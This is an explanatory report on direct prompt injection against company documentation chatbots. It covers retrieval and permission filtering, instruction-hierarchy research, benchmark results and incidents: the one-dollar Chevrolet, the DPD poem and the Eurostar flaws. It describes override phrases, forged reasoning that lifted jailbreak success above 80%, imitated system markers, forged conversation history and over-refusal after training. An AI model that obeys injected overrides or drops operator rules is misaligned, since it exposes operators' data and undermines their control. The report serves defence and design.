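# Direct prompt injection against internal documentation assistants

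## What a documentation assistant is and what direct prompt injection means

An internal documentation assistant is a chatbot that answers employees' questions from their company's own documents, such as the expenses policy, the holiday rules or the manual for the warehouse software. It uses a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce more text. The operator, the organisation or developer that deploys the assistant, writes its rules in plain language. A typical rule limits the assistant to one subject. Direct prompt injection is text that a user types to make the model break those rules.

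The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, has ranked prompt injection first in all three editions of its list of the ten most critical risks to applications built on language models. For the latest edition, OWASP (2026) compared its experts' ranking with thousands of recorded incidents. By incident count alone, prompt injection would not make the list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop the attack, so few clear cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if most successful injections gained the attacker nothing worth reporting. What an attacker can gain depends largely on what the assistant can access. The ranking also covers both text that users type and text that outsiders plant in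 documents, which makes it harder to judge the risk of direct injection alone.

### From question to answer

The example company used from here on is fictional, as are its documents and figures. Its assistant only answers questions about travel expenses. In version A, the simplest version, the assistant's only document is the travel handbook. An employee back from a late flight asks whether she can claim the taxi home from the airport.

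*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) divides an assistant of this kind into a block of operator instructions, a search component, the model, and a delivery layer that returns the answer, sometimes after a final filter. Ordinary software connects the parts. In the workflow Microsoft describes for developers, a login service first confirms who the employee is. The web application then sends her question and a token that proves her identity to an orchestrator, the program that runs the remaining steps.

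The orchestrator first searches the handbook. The operator has already split the handbook into passages, each perhaps a paragraph long, and computed an embedding for each one, which is a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. The orchestrator computes an embedding for the question too and finds the stored passages whose embeddings are closest to it. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, q·p / (|q||p|), where q and p are the embeddings treated as vectors. The cosine is near 1 when the texts are close in meaning, so a question about a taxi can match a passage that only mentions cabs. The orchestrator keeps a fixed number of the best matches, five in this company's case. Searching a document store this way and giving the results to the model along with the question is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

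Such a search measures only closeness. Unless someone adds a filter, it returns the five nearest passages regardless of their subject or who is asking.

Next the orchestrator assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before it answers. The context begins with the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions and is normally hidden from the user. In version A, the instructions are to answer only questions about travel expenses, rely on the handbook, and politely decline anything else. The five passages, any earlier turns of the conversation, and the employee's message follow. The model receives all this as a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). It answers that she can claim up to 60 euros for a taxi after eleven at night if she keeps the receipt, and the delivery layer displays the answer on her screen.

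Nowhere along this path did a piece of ordinary software check that the question was about travel. The login service checked a password and the search compared numbers. The restriction to travel exists only as a sentence in the context, and it holds only as far as the model follows that sentence. Ahmed and colleagues locate the weakness in exactly this arrangement: instructions and data arrive in one stream, with no separate channel for the operator's orders. (Later training can make a model favour the operator's text, with mixed success.)

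### Whose permissions apply

Everyone in the company may read the travel handbook, so version A doesn't have to limit which employees can see its contents. Once an operator loads other documents into the same store, the operator has to consider who may read each one, and there are two common ways to handle this.

The easy way is to have one shared index that the assistant reads through a service account, a login of its own. Chukwudozie (2026), in *Securing A Multi-Agent AI Solution Focused on User Context*, writes that many implementations use shared service accounts. Every request then reaches the document store under the same login, so the store cannot treat an intern differently from the finance director. Such an account can have very broad access. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026), an engineering team's report on a customer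 project, warns against the common shortcut of granting the application permission to read every site in the organisation's SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system.

The other way is permission filtering, which removes the passages that the user may not read before the model receives anything. In the customer project, the software that loaded the documents also looked up who could open each one and stored the list of permitted users and groups beside the text. When someone asked a question, the search returned only passages whose list included that person or one of their groups. The built-in version in Azure AI Search, a Microsoft search service, checks both whether the application may read the index at all and whether the user may read each document in the results. The assistant still has its own login under this scheme, but that login alone no longer determines which passages the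 model receives.

Filters can fail because the stored access lists are copies, so an employee who has lost access to a folder may still find its contents through the assistant until the next synchronisation. They can also fail when documents are split into passages, because Microsoft's sensitivity labels must be attached to every passage, and passages without them go unfiltered. Some teams filter only after the search has returned its results, when the restricted text has already reached the application. Any of these faults could expose restricted text to an employee who asks an innocent question. A working filter leaves very little for typed text to exploit, provided that it takes the user's identity from the login and never from the conversation.

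### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines a direct injection as user input that "directly alters the behavior of the model in unintended or unexpected ways". This includes accidents, such as an employee derailing the assistant with an oddly worded question. Deliberate attempts are more relevant to a company worried about its own staff, so this report uses "direct prompt injection" only for input that a user types in order to make the model act against the operator's instructions.

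In an indirect injection, the instructions come from outside the conversation. OWASP's entry lists websites and files as examples of such external sources. Typically, a third party hides instructions in a document, email or web page, and the model later reads them while serving someone else, who is often the victim. Ahmed and colleagues point out that one poisoned document can affect every user whose question retrieves it. A typed message affects only the conversation it is typed in, as long as the assistant can only reply and not take other actions.

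A jailbreak instead targets the training that makes a model refuse certain requests from anyone. An employee who gets the travel assistant to write a wedding speech has broken the operator's rule, but he doesn't need a jailbreak, because safety training doesn't forbid wedding speeches and any public chatbot would have written him one. He would need a jailbreak to get instructions for making a nerve agent, which a public chatbot would also refuse to give him. OWASP's 2025 entry classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection that makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. According to the entry, operators can use system prompts and input handling to limit injection, but preventing jailbreaks requires continual updates to the model's training.

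Writers often use the term more loosely than this. An earlier version of OWASP's *LLM01* entry gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection, and the 2025 version acknowledges that people often use the terms interchangeably. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* also notes that many people treat them as synonyms, but says the techniques differ. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) defines a jailbreak as disguising a harmful request as a harmless one, and an injection as disguising user input as a system instruction. Ahmed and colleagues count any attempt to give the model a new, unrestricted persona as direct injection, though many other writers would call that a jailbreak, and they exclude other kinds of jailbreak from their study. Success rates for "prompt injection" in two studies may therefore cover quite different attacks.

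### Where the name came from

According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company privately reported the model's vulnerability to prompt injection on 3 May 2022 but did not release its account until September. By then, the data scientist Riley Goodside had demonstrated the attack publicly in examples he posted on Twitter, which The Decoder reported soon afterwards. He instructed GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, to translate a text from English into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore the directions above and print a taunt instead, and the model printed the taunt. Goodside then added a warning to his own instruction that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not fall for them, but it printed the taunt again.

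The programmer Simon Willison named the attack within a day or so. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, took the term from SQL injection, an attack on databases. If a program pastes whatever the user types into a database command, a user who types a fragment of a command in place of a name can make the database run it. Applications built on GPT-3 likewise joined the developer's instructions and the user's text into one string. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input separately, and Willison hoped for a similar fix for prompt injection, with one slot for instructions and another for data. In April 2023 he added a note to the post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the architecture of language models at the time.

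Willison also got GPT-3 to print the developer's instructions along with its translation, and within days Twitter users had done much the same to a recruitment startup's bot. In November, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) distinguished two kinds of attack in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. Goal hijacking, such as making a model print a taunt, replaces the application's task with one the attacker chooses. Prompt leaking, which later writers often call system prompt extraction, gets the application to reveal its instructions.

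Perez and Ribeiro also measured both attacks, on 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications. Against the most capable GPT-3 model they tried, goal hijacking succeeded in 58.6% of attempts with a hostile target sentence and 70.0% with a harmless one. Prompt leaking succeeded in 23.6% of attempts with the best wording and 2.9% with the worst. Hijacking succeeded in only 13.8% of attempts against the smallest model, which they took as a sign that more capable models were more vulnerable. The models are now several generations old, and the attacks were short sentences that anyone could have typed. Their terms are still used, but neither covers an attempt to extract the passages a documentation assistant retrieves, because the applications they tested did things like correcting grammar and had no document store. Ahmed and colleagues use a broader category, data exfiltration, which covers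 the system prompt and any other private text in the context.

### One message, three assistants

An employee at the invented company has heard rumours of layoffs. He tells the travel assistant that its earlier instructions no longer apply and asks it for the restructuring plans.

In version A, the search returns the five closest passages, all from the travel handbook because nothing else is there. The model will probably decline and offer to help with expenses. If the override works and the model drops the travel rule, it may write some general remarks about restructuring or invent a convincing plan with departments and dates. It cannot produce the real memo, because no part of the memo is in the context. If he had asked for the system prompt, he might have learned what he already knew, that the assistant answers only questions about travel expenses.

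Version B searches a shared index of 1,000 passages through a service account, with no permission filtering, and again returns five passages per question. Forty of the 1,000 come from a confidential restructuring memo. A question about taxis will return none of the forty, but a question about restructuring may well return five, whereas five passages drawn at random would include 0.2 from the memo on average. The employee's message is now used first as the search query and then as part of the context. By the time the model starts its answer, text from the memo is already in the context, and the only remaining obstacle is the sentence in the system prompt about travel. If the override succeeds this time, the employee reads real passages from the memo. With permission filtering, the search would have skipped the memo, and he would have had no more access to it than in version A.

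Version C adds tools that look up staff records, edit them and send email. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request such as a database lookup, and ordinary software carries it out, in this company under the service account. OWASP's 2025 entry illustrates direct injection with a similar case: an attacker tells a customer support chatbot to ignore its guidelines, search private data stores and send emails. The same text could not cause a search or an email in version A, which has no private data store and no email tool. According to the entry, the damage depends largely on the business setting and on how much agency the system has. In the 2026 edition, "excessive agency", OWASP's term for assistants with more functions, permissions or autonomy than they need, rose from sixth place to third. If the model is the only check on requests in version C, an employee who gets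 it to ignore the travel rule can ask for a colleague's home address, and then ask it to change the bank account for that colleague's salary.

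## Model studies: why typed text can override the operator's rules

Whether the travel assistant follows the operator's rule or the employee's message depends on the model's computation. Researchers have studied that computation by examining the numbers a model produces while it processes a conversation. They have also given models contradictory instructions and counted how often the models followed each one.

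### One sequence of tokens

A developer sends a chat model its text in labelled pieces, such as a system message, a user message and the output of a tool. The provider's software joins the pieces into one sequence of tokens and inserts special tokens at the border of each piece to mark its role. A properly built service never produces these special tokens from what a user types, so the employee can't close his own message and open a new one in the operator's name. He can only type an imitation of a marker in ordinary characters.

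The model turns every token, including markers, into a list of numbers. A step called attention then mixes information from earlier tokens into each position. The weight that position t gives to token j is exp(q_t·k_j/√d), divided by the sum of the same expression over all the tokens that position t can draw on, where q_t and k_j are lists of d numbers that the model computes from the two tokens. After many rounds of attention, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token, p(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t), and it writes the answer one token at a time.

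Neither formula has a term for authority. The markers, the travel rule and the employee's message are all among the x's. A marker affects the answer only to the extent that the numbers produced by training give it an effect. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces the markers to a formatting trick. Users of early models typed labels such as "User" and "Assistant" so that the model would answer a question instead of following it with another question. Developers later replaced the labels with formal markers and now rely on them for security.

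The fix for SQL injection that Willison hoped to copy is the parameterised query. A program that looks up staff by name first sends the database a command with a gap where the name belongs. The database parses this command to determine which table to search and what to compare. The name arrives separately and goes into the gap as a value, without passing through the parser, the only component that could turn it into a command. If somebody types a command to delete the table, the database searches for a person with that name and finds nobody.

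A language model interprets a sentence and responds to it in one computation. It has no separate parser that sorts text into commands and values, so a designer can't protect it by keeping user text away from the parser. Direct injection is harder still to prevent because user messages ought to contain instructions. When the employee asks for the taxi rules in a table, the model should obey. A designer could aim for a model that never obeys retrieved documents, but the model has to obey user messages except where the operator has ruled something out. Recognising those exceptions requires understanding both the operator's rules and the user's message.

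*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 proposal to add a learned list of numbers representing the role to every token, instead of marking only where each role's text begins and ends. This may stop the role from fading over a long text. But the model still has to learn how to use this signal, so the method too falls short of what a parameterised query guarantees.

### Role confusion

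A model that obeys the wrong instruction may have identified the roles correctly but ignored their ranking, or it may have failed to identify who wrote the text. To distinguish these failures, Ye and colleagues measured which role a model internally assigns to each token.

They used a role probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal numbers at one token and outputs a probability for each role. They trained it on ordinary web text that wasn't part of any conversation, placing the same passages between the markers for five roles: system message, user message, tool output, the model's answer, and the private reasoning that many current models write before they answer. Because the words were identical in every role, the probe could only learn the differences that the markers caused in the model's internal numbers.

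They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening, processed by the open model gpt-oss-20b. With correct markers, the probe gave the tokens of the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% when the researchers removed all the markers and 85% when they wrapped the whole conversation in user markers. In that last case, the same tokens had only a 2% probability of being "user" text. Although the probe had learned nothing about style, the style of the text affected the model's internal state in the same way as the markers, and had the stronger effect when the two conflicted. In a larger test of 200 real conversations and four models, text in the style of a user still scored 76–88% for "user" and at most 20% for "tool" when placed inside tool markers.

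To test whether this affects behaviour, Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning to 313 harmful requests. A second model wrote the forgery in the style of the target's own reasoning and included a justification for complying. The attack success rate, here the share of requests that got harmful help, was 0–4% for six OpenAI models when the requests were plain or used standard jailbreaks. With the forgery, it rose to over 80% for three of the models and to between 17% and 52% for the other three, all versions of GPT-5.

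The quality of the argument had little effect. Nonsensical justifications, such as one based on the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, against 63% for plausible ones. Rewording the forgeries to remove the stylistic habits of the target's reasoning, while keeping the argument, cut success from 61% to 10%. Across 626 attempts, success rose from 9% in the group with the lowest probe scores for resemblance to reasoning to 90% in the group with the highest. The rewording experiment is better evidence for the effect of style than this correlation, because a probe can detect information that a model never uses. Rewording could have weakened the text in some other way, but a weaker argument is an unlikely explanation, since absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones.

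The result applies only partly to a documentation assistant. The forged reasoning arrived in a typed message, but it targeted the models' safety training, which makes it a jailbreak rather than an attack on an operator's rule. In a second experiment, the researchers hid a command to upload a secret file in web pages that an agent was summarising, and varied the wording around it. The success rate rose from 2% to 70% as the command scored higher for "user". That is indirect injection, where the attacker gains by passing for the user, whereas an employee using a documentation assistant is already the user and would have to pass for the operator.

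The study provides less evidence on that case. The further a token was from the start of the context, the less its internal state resembled that of system text, and adding system markers made no difference. This works against the employee, whose message comes last, but it also suggests that rules near the end of a long system prompt influence the model less than the operator expects. The probes also require access to a model's internal numbers, and Ye and colleagues used them on only four models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters. It is not known whether the largest commercial models have the same internal weakness.

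### How developers train the hierarchy

The instruction hierarchy is the trained rule that operator instructions outrank user instructions, which outrank text in documents. A team at OpenAI proposed it in 2024 and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow it. The team split requests into parts and placed them at different levels of the hierarchy. The model learned to answer the whole request when the parts were compatible, and to ignore any lower-level part that conflicted with a higher one. The team used other models to write attacks for the training data, including attempts to extract the system prompt.

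Guo and colleagues, also at OpenAI, define the rule with sets. B_0 is the set of all possible responses, and C_i is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role i, counting down from the highest. B_i is the overlap of B_{i−1} and C_i, or just B_{i−1} if they don't overlap. In version A, the operator's instructions leave only answers about travel expenses and polite refusals. If an employee asks for an answer in French, only the French responses remain. If he asks for a wedding speech, there is no overlap, so his request doesn't change the set and the model should decline. The definition describes the result the developers want. No program computes these sets when the model answers, and training can only make the right response more likely.

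OpenAI's current version has four levels: system, developer, user and tool. OpenAI's own instructions are at the top level, and a company that builds on its models normally writes the developer message. The scores for developer–user conflicts are therefore the relevant ones for such a company.

To train GPT-5-Mini, Guo and colleagues wrote simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, each with a short program to check whether a reply complied. An attacker model without safety guardrails tested user messages on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them based on the results. GPT-5-Mini then answered the final message several times, the program scored the answers, and training made the compliant ones more likely. The attacks became harder as the model improved.

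Average compliance over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. In an internal set of multi-turn conversations, it rose from 83% to 95% when developer and user instructions conflicted, and from 84% to 95% when system and user instructions conflicted. Paid testers who could refine their attacks over dozens of attempts still succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%. The trained model did slightly worse in ordinary chat, where its win rate against the older o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

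A model can also do well on such tests by refusing too much. When Guo and colleagues left out the training examples in which a harmless request only looks forbidden, average compliance rose a little further, to 95.7%, but helpfulness on their safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. A travel assistant with this fault might refuse to explain the taxi limit because the handbook page is marked "internal".

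The habit also depends on which conflicts the training examples contain. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) distinguish goals, which are what a task should accomplish, from constraints on how to do it. They found no conflicts between two goals in the training sets that OpenAI and NVIDIA had published, so they wrote 9,544 examples. In each, the system message gives an operation to perform on the user's message, and the user's message gives a different operation to perform on the system message. A model that follows the user in these examples prints an altered copy of the system message, which is a small-scale form of system prompt extraction.

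Recent small models often failed on these examples before any extra training. Chen and colleagues then trained two of them, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B-it, and measured performance under conflict as a share of performance without conflict on four benchmarks with different tasks. The share rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen and 19.4 for Gemma. The researchers describe the models as learning to treat the operator's text as a function and the user's text as its data. This is similar to what a parameterised query does, except that the models learn it as a tendency from examples. The researchers didn't test attackers who adapt to the trained models, and leave open whether the gains would hold against them.

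### Tests that set the operator against the user

The older results were poor even when nobody was attacking. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) combined 100 everyday writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible formatting rules, such as at least ten sentences against fewer than five. They put one rule in the system message and the other in the user message with the task, then swapped them, which gave 1,200 cases. Software, rather than a human or a model, checked which rule each response satisfied.

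The six models, all from 2024, followed a single rule 74.8–90.8% of the time when nothing contradicted it. When instructions conflicted, they obeyed only the system message in 9.6% (Qwen2.5-7B) to 45.8% (GPT-4o mini) of responses, averaged over several ways of writing the prompts. Telling the model in the system message that it must always follow the rule helped some models, and raised GPT-4o to 63.8% on the simpler prompts. The models also had preferences unrelated to which message had priority. For example, all of them favoured lower case over capitals. They rarely mentioned the contradiction (0.1–20.3% of the time), so an operator reading the logs would often see a normal-looking answer that broke the rule.

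Formatting rules are a narrow basis for judging security. A user who asks for five sentences isn't attacking anything, and a model might reasonably let the user decide the length. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is broader, testing 13 models on 3,538 examples in nine tasks. GPT-4o's average score fell from 91.9 without layered instructions to 70.0 when the layers conflicted. The best open model, Qwen-2 72B, fell from 87.6 to 47.8. These averages include conflicts with tool output, which an employee typing in a chat window doesn't control.

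Two of the nine tasks come much closer to direct injection. The system message tells the model to grant access only to someone with the right password, and the user's message tries either to make it grant access anyway or to extract the instructions containing the password. GPT-4o withstood 91.2% of the first kind of attack and 96.7% of the second. Claude 3 Sonnet withstood 46.6% and 60.1%, and Llama 3.1 70B about a quarter of each. Zhang and colleagues think OpenAI's hierarchy training probably explains GPT-4o's lead. That is plausible, but the companies have published too little about their training to confirm it.

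By 2026, the typical score was much higher. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, a study from the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between a system message and a single user message, with five runs each. The models kept to the system message 84.6% of the time on average, after weighting the kinds of rule equally. Commercial models averaged 88.7% and models with openly available weights 78.6%, a difference that matters to a company that runs an open model on its own servers to keep its documents private. A selection of the results, in per cent:

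| Model | All system–user conflicts | Rules on topic and stance | Rules on disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3 | 97.9 | 95.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 97.7 | 96.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 98.9 | 68.5 |
| GPT 5.2 | 90.8 | 89.7 | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 95.4 | 70.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 72.6 | 56.0 |
| Mean of all 32 | 84.6 | 93.8 | 82.0 |

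The travel rule restricts topics, and models followed that kind of rule best. Compliance averaged 97.1% in the tests that allowed the model to discuss only certain topics. Models were worse at following rules about withholding information, and Grok 4.20's results show that a good overall score can hide this. They did worst on rules about which tools they may use. They followed a ban on all tool calls only 53.2% of the time, which should worry the operator of version C more than the operator of version A.

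The wording of the system message considerably affected compliance with the rule. On a shared set of direct requests, compliance rose from 78.3% with a plainly stated rule to 93.2% when the message also told the model to ignore attempts to override it. A third version, which added a scripted refusal, scored 85.0%. However, McCauley and colleagues counted responses that followed the rule but omitted the script as failures, so the lower score doesn't show that the script weakened the rule.

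OpenAI's reports show a similar trend, with at least one setback. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes two tests much like the guard tasks in IHEval. One tests whether a malicious user can extract a secret from the system prompt, and the other tests whether the user can get the model to say "access granted" without meeting a secret condition. OpenAI acknowledged that gpt-5-main, the faster of its two main models, had regressed on these tests, and promised a fix.

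A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 99.99% robustness against direct injection and calls the test saturated. The test used automated attackers, and OpenAI had trained the model against one of the same family, so a person with an unfamiliar idea might succeed more often. If OpenAI averaged over single attempts, as it did for the indirect attacks in the same section, the figure is also a poor measure of robustness against someone who keeps trying.

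No group ran the same test on every generation of models, so these numbers don't form a trend line, but differences between tests can't explain an improvement this large. In 2024, leading models regularly broke the operator's simple formatting rules when a user's text contradicted them, whereas the better models of 2026 follow the operator's text in well over 90% of cases. Small and open models lag behind, so an operator who picks one to save money can't assume that GPT-6 Astra's results apply to it.

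### Forms of override

Attempts to override the operator differ in what they exploit, and many messages combine several approaches.

- An employee who claims authority tells the model that he is an administrator, or that the legal department has approved his request.
- One who reframes the task asks for something that appears to fall within the rules, such as a translation or a worked example, but whose content is what the operator wanted to withhold.
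- Imitated formatting makes part of a user message look like a system message or a record of earlier turns.
- Gradual pressure spreads the request over several turns, so that each message asks for only slightly more than the model has already given.

Under the set definition, a user who reframes a request is looking for an overlap that the operator didn't foresee. For example, a wedding speech about the groom's expense claims is arguably about travel expenses.

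Most evidence on claimed authority comes from disagreements about facts. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) measured how often models gave up an answer to an economics question when a user objected, and found that they generally did so more often when the user claimed greater expertise. This doesn't show that they would drop an operator's rule as readily. Guo and colleagues tested imitated formatting with a fake system message that gives the attacker authority, and GPT-5-Mini resisted it considerably better after training.

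These studies tested gradual pressure the least, since both Geng and colleagues and McCauley and colleagues used a single user message. One IHEval task added a scripted reply and a follow-up message. The six models in its main results all scored higher on this version than on the single-turn one, but a script can't adjust its pressure to the model's answers. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with attackers that adapt over several turns and reports an improvement on earlier models, but those attackers sought harmful content, so the result is about jailbreaks.

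### User text in the system prompt

Sometimes the operator's own program gives a user's text the higher rank of a system message. Suppose the company wants the travel assistant to adapt its tone to the reader, so its program copies each employee's job title from the staff directory into the system prompt. If employees can edit their own titles, one of them can enter an instruction there, and the model will receive it between the operator's markers. Hierarchy training then makes the model more likely to follow that instruction, because it trains the model to follow system messages more faithfully.

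GitHub's *System prompt injection*, a page in the documentation for its code-scanning tool CodeQL, treats letting user input into a system prompt or tool description as a programming error and rates its severity at 7.8. CodeQL searches source code for paths by which this can happen. In GitHub's example, a web application lets the user choose a persona for the chatbot and pastes the choice into the system message.

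GitHub suggests two fixes. One is to send the persona in a user message, with a system message that tells the model to adopt it and ignore any other instructions it contains. This puts the text at the right level, but its effect still depends on the model's training. The other is to check the choice against a fixed list, such as pirate, teacher and poet, and reject everything else before the model runs. Ordinary software does the checking, so the user can't persuade it to make an exception. This gives the same kind of certainty as a parameterised query, but it only works for inputs with a short list of permitted values, which rules out employees' questions.

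### Winning the conflict and reaching the data

In the tests above, the researchers put every secret into the context themselves. The guard in IHEval could reveal the password because its instructions contained it. The scores therefore measure the chance that the user's instruction prevails. They do not measure what an operator has placed within the model's reach. A model has the same benchmark score in versions A and B, although only version B could show the employee the restructuring memo.

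## Case reports: what an attacker gains from a chatbot without tools

A chatbot without tools can draw only on the text in its context and what its model learned in training. A typed message can change how the model uses this material, but it can't retrieve a document that isn't in the context. The chatbot also can't change anything outside the conversation, because it only produces text. Both limits hold even if an attack overrides every rule the operator wrote, so they cap the damage regardless of how often attacks succeed.

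### What version A can give away

A chatbot's answer can reveal no more about a confidential document than its context already does, provided the document played no part in training. Call the context X, the answer Y and the document D. The model calculates the probability of each possible answer from X and its weights, the numbers that training fixed, so p(Y | X, D) = p(Y | X). Given the same context, rewriting or deleting the document would not change these probabilities. It follows that I(Y; D) ≤ I(X; D), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another.

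In version A, the context holds nothing confidential, so even a fully successful injection gets the employee only a few sentences of instructions about expenses and a general-purpose chatbot that the company pays for. If the chatbot invents a restructuring memo, a detail in it may happen to be right, but he can't tell which one.

An attacker may gain more if the operator has trained the model further on internal documents. Their contents may then be in the weights, where a search filter can't control which readers see them. In its published severity ratings, Microsoft grades the reconstruction of confidential training records as Important, one step below the top grade. An operator who uses a bought-in model and supplies documents only through search avoids this problem.

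### A one-dollar car and a rude poem

The best-known public cases involve customer service bots, and they fit the bound closely. In 2023, the musician and software engineer Chris White noticed that the chat window on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, ran on ChatGPT. He asked it for a Python program, a request unrelated to cars, and it wrote one. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), his screenshots spread and other people joined in. One of them told the bot to agree with everything the customer said and to present its replies as binding offers, then got it to accept one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe. The public AI Incident Database has an account of the exchange.

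Business Insider's reporter pointed out that the agreement wasn't legally binding. Fullpath, which supplied the bot, shut it down on that dealer's site. Its chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, said the bot had never disclosed any of the dealership's confidential data.

DPD, a European parcel company, had a similar experience in January 2024. Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, was looking for a missing parcel, but the company's chatbot couldn't connect him with a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*, reports that he asked for a joke, then a poem about how bad the bot was, and got both. The bot mentioned a rule against swearing, then swore when he asked it to, but he got no closer to finding his parcel. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI component, though the chatbot seemed to be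 back online within days.

If DPD's explanation is right, part of the cause may have been a faulty update rather than anything clever in his messages. Nobody obtained private data or changed a record in either incident. Anyone could have typed the same poem in a text editor, but it was newsworthy because it appeared in DPD's own chat window. The company was embarrassed and went without the bot for a few days.

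An internal assistant has a smaller audience, but the one-dollar car suggests a related risk. Suppose an employee gets the travel assistant to write that it approves a 900-euro hotel bill, and he attaches a screenshot to his claim. The bot hasn't moved any money, but the company will pay if a finance clerk accepts the screenshot as authorisation. The operator can prevent this by making sure nobody treats a chat answer as a decision.

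### What Pen Test Partners found at Eurostar

The Eurostar case involved more skill. Ross Donald of the security company Pen Test Partners tested the chatbot on the train operator's website under Eurostar's programme for reporting vulnerabilities. *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) describes four weaknesses, all familiar from ordinary web applications.

With each new customer message, the browser sent the whole conversation to Eurostar's server. A filter there checked the newest message for forbidden content and signed it if it passed, but the server never verified the signatures on earlier messages. Donald could therefore send a harmless new message, rewrite the older ones in his browser, and have the server pass the altered history to the model as trusted context. This gave him more power than the employee who types an imitation of an earlier turn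 into his own message, because the server sent Donald's forged turns to the model as part of the real conversation.

After getting past the filter, Donald got the bot to reveal its system prompt and the name of the underlying model. He also got it to return HTML of his choosing, which the chat window displayed without removing anything dangerous. The remaining weakness was that the server accepted simple made-up strings as conversation and message identifiers, when it should have accepted only those it had issued.

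Donald wrote that the injection did not expose other users' data. Eurostar said it had never connected the bot to customer accounts, according to City AM's *Eurostar's new AI chatbot left customers exposed*. The bot could do little beyond answering questions, and Donald was more concerned about what the same flaws would mean once it could handle bookings or personal details.

The researcher reported the flaws to Eurostar in June 2025 and heard nothing for weeks. Eurostar had meanwhile outsourced its reporting programme and at first had no record of his message. At one point, it suggested that the researchers were attempting blackmail. Eurostar fixed the flaws before he published his findings.

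### Whether this counts as a vulnerability

mldangelo, a developer who works on Promptfoo, an open-source tool for testing language models against attacks, wrote a rebuttal to Donald's report. In his view, a vulnerability requires an attacker to cross a security boundary, such as the one between two customers' accounts, and someone to demonstrate the harm. He argues that most of what Donald showed meets neither condition. Getting past the filter only let Donald steer the model with different text, which anyone can do with a language model, and the bot had no privileged functions to misuse. mldangelo accepts that the unfiltered HTML was a real bug, though of low severity as demonstrated. He would have called the rest vulnerabilities if Donald had read another customer's chats, changed a booking, or run code in a support agent's browser.

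That standard seems right for judging severity on the day of the test. It's less useful for deciding what to repair, because the operator may add the booking function later and forget that the filter never worked. Donald conceded that the issues weren't desperately serious.

Large vendors have written rules close to mldangelo's standard. Microsoft grades a prompt injection by its security impact. An injection is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without the victim doing anything, and Important if the victim has to click something. Microsoft gives a lower grade to an injection that only influences the generated output. It also states that extracting a service's system prompt "is not considered to be a vulnerability", but it rates extracting what another user typed as Important when the text is confidential.

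Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised on 20 October 2026, pays researchers up to 8,000 dollars for a complete report of a flaw graded Critical in the category that includes prompt injection, 4,000 for one graded Important and 1,000 for one graded Moderate. Injections that affect only the attacker typically earn nothing, as do attempts to leak the system prompt.

Microsoft's position on system prompts has hardened. In 2023, its *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* already excluded manipulated answers that only the attacker sees. But it still listed prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability, whose severity depended on how confidential the prompt was.

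Google has also narrowed its rewards for prompt injection. The rules Google (2023) published for its AI products covered injections that invisibly changed a victim's account, but not jailbreaks in the user's own session. They covered prompt extraction only if the prompt contained sensitive information. In October 2025, Google launched a separate AI reward programme that excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, as Arghire reported for SecurityWeek. An employee who jailbroke a Google chatbot in his own session would therefore earn no reward under either set of rules. The one exception, under the older rules, would be if he found sensitive information in the prompt.

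These rules suit a vendor that must protect millions of unrelated customers from one another, but they fit an internal assistant less well. An employee who extracts a restructuring memo from a private document store harms the company, even if he hasn't accessed any colleague's account. An operator who copied the vendors' test word for word could rate that leak as less serious than it is.

### Russell's rejected reports

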